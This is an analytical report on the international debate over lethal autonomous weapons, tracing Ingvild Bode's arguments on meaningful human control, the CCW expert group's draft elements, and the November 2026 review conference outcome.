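At the expert group, American delegates have presented systems such as Phalanx and Aegis as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. The case for them is reasonable, since Phalanx mainly shoots at incoming missiles, operates close to the ship it protects, and could get the crew killed if it responded more slowly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted much of this in 2020, when it wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts wrote their report partly to challenge that judgement.

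Like Russia, France has sought to leave some existing systems out. Its 2021 *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* proposed that any framework exclude remotely piloted weapons, automated systems and systems with autonomy only in lesser functions. Excluding automated systems may cause problems because the line between automated and autonomous is unclear. Bode and Watts note that governments may call a weapon "automated" because the word implies more human control.

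In the abstract of a 2021 talk, the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, Bode described two ways delegations respond to existing weapons, ignoring the emerging norm and, less often, acknowledging it positively. By 2023 she had added a third, "distancing". The Russian position fits this third response, while the American one is a clear case of positive acknowledgement. Qiao-Franco, Bode and colleagues on her AutoNorms team also submitted a paper to the group's chair, *Written Contribution by the AutoNorms Project* (2021).

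Bode objects to leaving existing systems out because negotiators would then approve the kind of control those systems allow. If a treaty required meaningful human control but treated Phalanx as already compliant, a state developing a new weapon could give its operator the same few seconds and claim to meet the standard. Existing practice would become a legal minimum without negotiators having debated whether a few seconds are enough.

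Since 1987, American law has barred missile defence systems from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Congress never defined an affirmative decision. Hawley concluded that the law had barely affected how the army builds and operates such systems, and that in practice a "warm body" at the control station was enough. This case supports Bode's argument better than the accidents do, because it concerns a binding rule whose meaning came from the practice it was supposed to govern.

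Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues instead that people can exercise control before an attack, because limits and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve clear responsibility even when nobody supervises a weapon as it selects and engages targets. If Wood is right, the seconds available to an operator matter less than how carefully somebody set those limits. The Tornado case can support either side. Better classification criteria might have saved the aircraft, as Wood's argument suggests. But the criteria were wrong and the weapon's crew could not correct them, which is why Bode and Watts also want control at the point of use.

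Bode and Watts go further and want international law to require the three conditions for human control, which range from understanding the system to being able to question it. Taken literally, the conditions could rule out automatic defence against ballistic missiles, which Hawley considers too complex and too fast for direct human participation. States that depend on these defences would probably reject the conditions. An openly negotiated exception for weapons that only intercept missiles might meet their concern without setting the standard for other weapons.

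Bode has since shifted her emphasis from the use of a weapon towards its design. In 2021 she and Watts called interaction at the point of use "the decisive element". In the profile by Ruigrok, she says the choices that determine control often come during design, and that little can change once a weapon is in service. The positions are compatible, since a designer decides what an operator will be able to see and question. But her later position makes the guiding principles' reference to a weapon's whole life cycle look more useful than the early critics allowed.

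### "Control" and "judgment"

States also disagree about which word should describe the human role. The United States favours "judgment", the term in its Pentagon directive, while many supporters of new law want "control". *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* quotes the expert group's call for clarification of the interaction required, "including elements of control and judgment".

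The choice matters in practice because control suggests that somebody can still direct or stop the weapon, whereas a commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding that the threat justifies switching on automatic mode, and then take no part in the individual engagements. The two are easily confused. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release", yet British military doctrine describes an automatic mode in which the weapon can destroy incoming rockets. Both statements can be true if turning on that mode counts as authorisation.

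By 2025 the chair's rolling text had combined the terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The compromise kept both camps working on the draft, but "context-appropriate" leaves open how much human judgement and control is required, just as the 2019 principles did. Bode treats "oversight" and "judgement" as variations on human control and is more concerned with what the people involved have to do.

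Software that recommends targets makes that question more pressing, because a person still formally makes every decision. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, AutoNorms warned that people remain "officially in control" of selecting and engaging targets while their exact role is in doubt. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions without time to check them is not really exercising judgment. The requirement for a person to review such targets, which the American and Russian delegations had deleted in September 2026, probably mattered more than the choice between the two words, because it would have given that person a specific task.

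## Prohibitions, regulations and the routes to a treaty

Bode has argued in public for new law on autonomous weapons since 2018, but her reasons have changed. That year she wrote an article for general readers in The Conversation, which The Next Web also published as *AI has already been weaponized* (2018). She argued that humanitarian law depends on human judgements that machines cannot make. Whether someone counts as a civilian or a combatant depends on the situation, and the legal definition is not written in a form that programmers can turn into code. She added that operators already find it hard to question targets proposed by software they do not understand. She concluded that states could prevent more breaches of the law only by negotiating "new international law curbing their use". The headline called for a ban, but the article did not say which weapons the new law should prohibit.

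This argument is partly a forecast about technology, and it is stronger for some targets than for others. A weapon that attacks people has to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool, whereas one that attacks incoming missiles does not. The argument therefore supports strict rules on weapons aimed at people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

In 2023 Bode and colleagues argued that without legal rules, military practice would continue to set the standard of human control. Better software would not solve this problem, because even a very accurate weapon could lower that standard.

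In March 2026 Bode wrote about AI companies, which could also end up setting the standard. Her co-authors were the lawyer Jessica Dorsey, the political theorist Elke Schwarz, the engineer Zena Assaad and the ethicist Neil Renic. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement, which reportedly stops its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

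In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) praised Anthropic's refusal but did not want safety to depend on it. They wrote that a company's restrictions can add a layer of precaution but cannot replace the legal review of new weapons that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Only some states carry out such reviews, and their rigour varies. Anthropic had also objected mainly because current models were unreliable, which leaves room for the same use once the models improve. OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, since the Pentagon writes some of the policy that would trigger it.

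Dorsey, Schwarz, Bode, Assaad and Renic were just as unwilling to leave the decision to governments. They pointed to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which had begun that weekend and which they considered illegal. They called for binding international rules on both autonomous weapons and software that supports targeting decisions. A treaty would only partly solve the problem they describe, because each government would still apply the rules to its own weapons. But other governments could at least hold it to an agreed text.

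### How the two-tier approach works

The 2026 article leaves the content of those rules open. Bode and colleagues were more specific in 2023, when they drew on a 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed to target human beings. States would regulate the rest by limiting, among other things, the types of target, how long a weapon operates and over what area.

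A small drone might circle over a battlefield, compare what its camera sees with a stored profile, and dive onto the first match without human approval. The ICRC's proposal would ban this drone if its software rewrote the profile in flight, so that the commander could not tell what it would attack. The proposal would also ban the drone if an army loaded the profile of a person carrying a rifle, however accurately it recognised rifles.

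The same drone would be legal, within limits, if it were loaded with the profile of a tank. The army might have to switch it off after 20 minutes and keep it over open country where staff had checked for civilians. The time limit matters because a family could drive into the area an hour after the check. The attack could still kill the tank's crew, since the ban concerns what the weapon is aimed at, not whom it harms.

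Bode and colleagues supported rules of this kind and noted that 70 states had backed the combination of prohibitions and regulations in a joint statement to the UN General Assembly in October 2022. But they cautioned that such rules would contain ambiguities that leave governments "room for manoeuvre" when they apply them at home, and that the rules' success would depend on how far they address norms that practice has already set.

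Both problems affect the imagined drone. An army could give the drone the profile of a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back and say it was targeting a vehicle, although the purpose was to kill the people in it. Some anti-personnel loitering munitions already stay in the air for up to six hours, so a government that owns them has a motive to argue that six hours is a reasonable limit. Negotiators who wanted a shorter limit would have to discuss existing weapons openly, which many delegations have avoided.

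### The expert group's text

The expert group's draft of December 2025 followed the two-tier structure but put most of its detail in the regulations. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits using LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, which comes close to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. The other prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and attacks on civilians, all of which humanitarian law already forbids whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

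The draft does not ban weapons aimed at people. It recommends restricting LAWS to "military objects", which would exclude soldiers if read literally. But this is only one of several measures that states "should" take, so an army that used LAWS against soldiers would be ignoring only a recommendation.

The recommended measures are more useful than the prohibitions because they add detail that existing law lacks. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning, and make sure it can be switched off in time or disable itself. They should also test weapons in realistic simulations, provide interfaces that operators understand, and counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Several of these measures address the Patriot's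 failures in 2003.

An earlier draft was stricter about human control. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version prohibited LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the wording was only that such control is "needed" and that states "should ensure" it.

Many governments were nonetheless ready to negotiate from the text. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at more than 70, including 66 CCW members.

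The group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the late American and Russian cuts. Its description of LAWS covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect and without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that theNATURE of a system depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

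The imagined drone would therefore count as a LAWS if an army sent it to look for any tank in a valley. If staff had already identified a column of tanks and sent the drone to attack it, the army could argue that the description did not apply, even though the drone would still select which tank to hit.

The description could also be too broad. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that the new wording might cover any sensor or analysis program that can feed a targeting network, and that states might then have to review it as part of a weapon. In den Bosch said the two versions mean the same thing.

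Before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations, that the word "must" only restates duties a state already has, and that "control" does not mean constant direct human control in every phase of use. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Turkey could join the consensus because the text allows this reading. Bode and colleagues had expected this room for manoeuvre.

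Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but still wanted to use the text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted the deletion of "important paragraphs" but called the remaining elements a solid basis for negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch reached a similar judgement in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position had not changed.

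For the final session, the ICRC (2026) said a treaty would still have to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A civilian truck becomes a military objective only when a force uses it for military purposes, and a sensor can easily miss that difference. The rule would settle the pickup truck case because the drone would not be allowed to hunt for trucks at all.

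### Two routes around consensus

Bode and colleagues described two alternatives for supporters who cannot get such rules past the objectors in Geneva. States could vote to begin negotiations in the UN General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. Or a group of states could set up a separate forum and write a treaty there.

They cite the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 as precedents for using the Assembly. The Arms Trade Treaty's negotiating conference also worked by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked adoption of the text. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Moving the talks to New York therefore does not by itself remove the veto. The states that set up the negotiations also have to choose majority voting or be willing to call a vote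 at the end.

The treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW, after attempts to secure bans within it had failed. CCW members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 without banning them, and Canada responded by inviting governments to sign a full ban in Ottawa in 1997. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference declined to open negotiations on a cluster munitions ban. Norway then launched its own process, which produced a treaty in 18 months. A separate forum is faster because the states that join it already want a result, but it needs a government willing to organise the work and take the diplomatic criticism. Bode and colleagues consider such leadership decisive and suggest that it could come from the Global South.

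The Assembly took up autonomous weapons soon after their article appeared, though its approach was much more cautious than the route they had described. In Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on the challenges these weapons raise and to report back in 2024, but it did not open negotiations. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and 152 states voted for it in the full Assembly.

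A second resolution, in 2024, convened two days of informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025. All UN members could attend, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution urged the expert group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States, which had voted for the two earlier resolutions, joined Russia in opposing this one.

These votes show that supporters have a large majority, but they have not used it to start negotiations. A government can easily vote for a report or a consultation, and a vote for a resolution does not commit it to join a treaty. Many supporters also still preferred Geneva. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol in 25 days of meetings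 during 2027. Several governments that might have led a process outside the CCW were thus giving the consensus forum another chance.

### A treaty without the major powers

China, Russia and the United States would probably stay out of a treaty written elsewhere. Bode and colleagues accept this but think the treaty would still be worthwhile, because it could make autonomous weapons less legitimate even in countries that did not join. They compare it with the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which did not need the early support of states that possessed the weapons. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty likewise hope to make keeping nuclear weapons harder to justify, morally and politically.

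The nuclear case is the least encouraging of these. Bode and colleagues quote the political scientist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who objects that the treaty banning nuclear weapons puts no normative pressure on states "convinced of the utility" of them. They answer that it still contributes to a longer process of delegitimisation, but this is hard to test because the process has no deadline. The landmine treaty has a better record, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their withdrawal from it in 2025, after the article appeared. They cited the threat from Russia, so stigma evidently weakens when a government believes it needs the weapon.

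Stigma is also harder to apply to autonomous weapons. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2021 that campaigners should not simply copy the earlier campaigns, because autonomy is much harder to picture than a mine. They recommended putting more weight on human dignity and on a positive duty to keep people in control. Violations would also be difficult to prove, so critics could not easily shame a government for them. A mine in a field proves that somebody laid it, but the wreck of the imagined drone would look the same whether or not an operator had approved the strike. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows how long such a question can stay open.

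A treaty could have more effect through the arms market. If many of the states that buy air defence systems and loitering munitions joined, manufacturers who wanted their business would have to supply weapons with the required time limits, target restrictions and means of switching them off. This would work without the major powers' approval, but the rules would have to be precise, because engineers would not know what to change under a general duty to keep "appropriate" human control.

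States could agree on some of these requirements without a treaty. Blanchard, of the Stockholm institute, argued in 2026 against treating this as an all-or-nothing choice. Bode and colleagues also allowed for a political declaration or a guide to best practice. Their preference for binding law is reasonable, because a government can drop a guideline as easily as it adopted it. But a non-binding guide that specified how long a weapon may search could change practice more than a treaty that left this unspecified.

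### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference had to decide whether the agreed elements would become a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, objecting delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around the main parts of the proposal. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Under another draft, the protocol would mostly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

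The supporters made concessions through Friday night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still contained a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

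The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reported that the experts have two years to write the text and that states had not decided whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so supporters of a treaty got an earlier deadline, as well as a more definite task than the old one of formulating elements. But a list of recommended practices with no prohibitions would fulfil the new mandate, and any member can still block a stronger text.

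Schwarz, Bode's co-author on the March article, told Løvold that the result "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. They do not have to wait for the two years to end, because neither a General Assembly vote nor a separate treaty process requires CCW approval.
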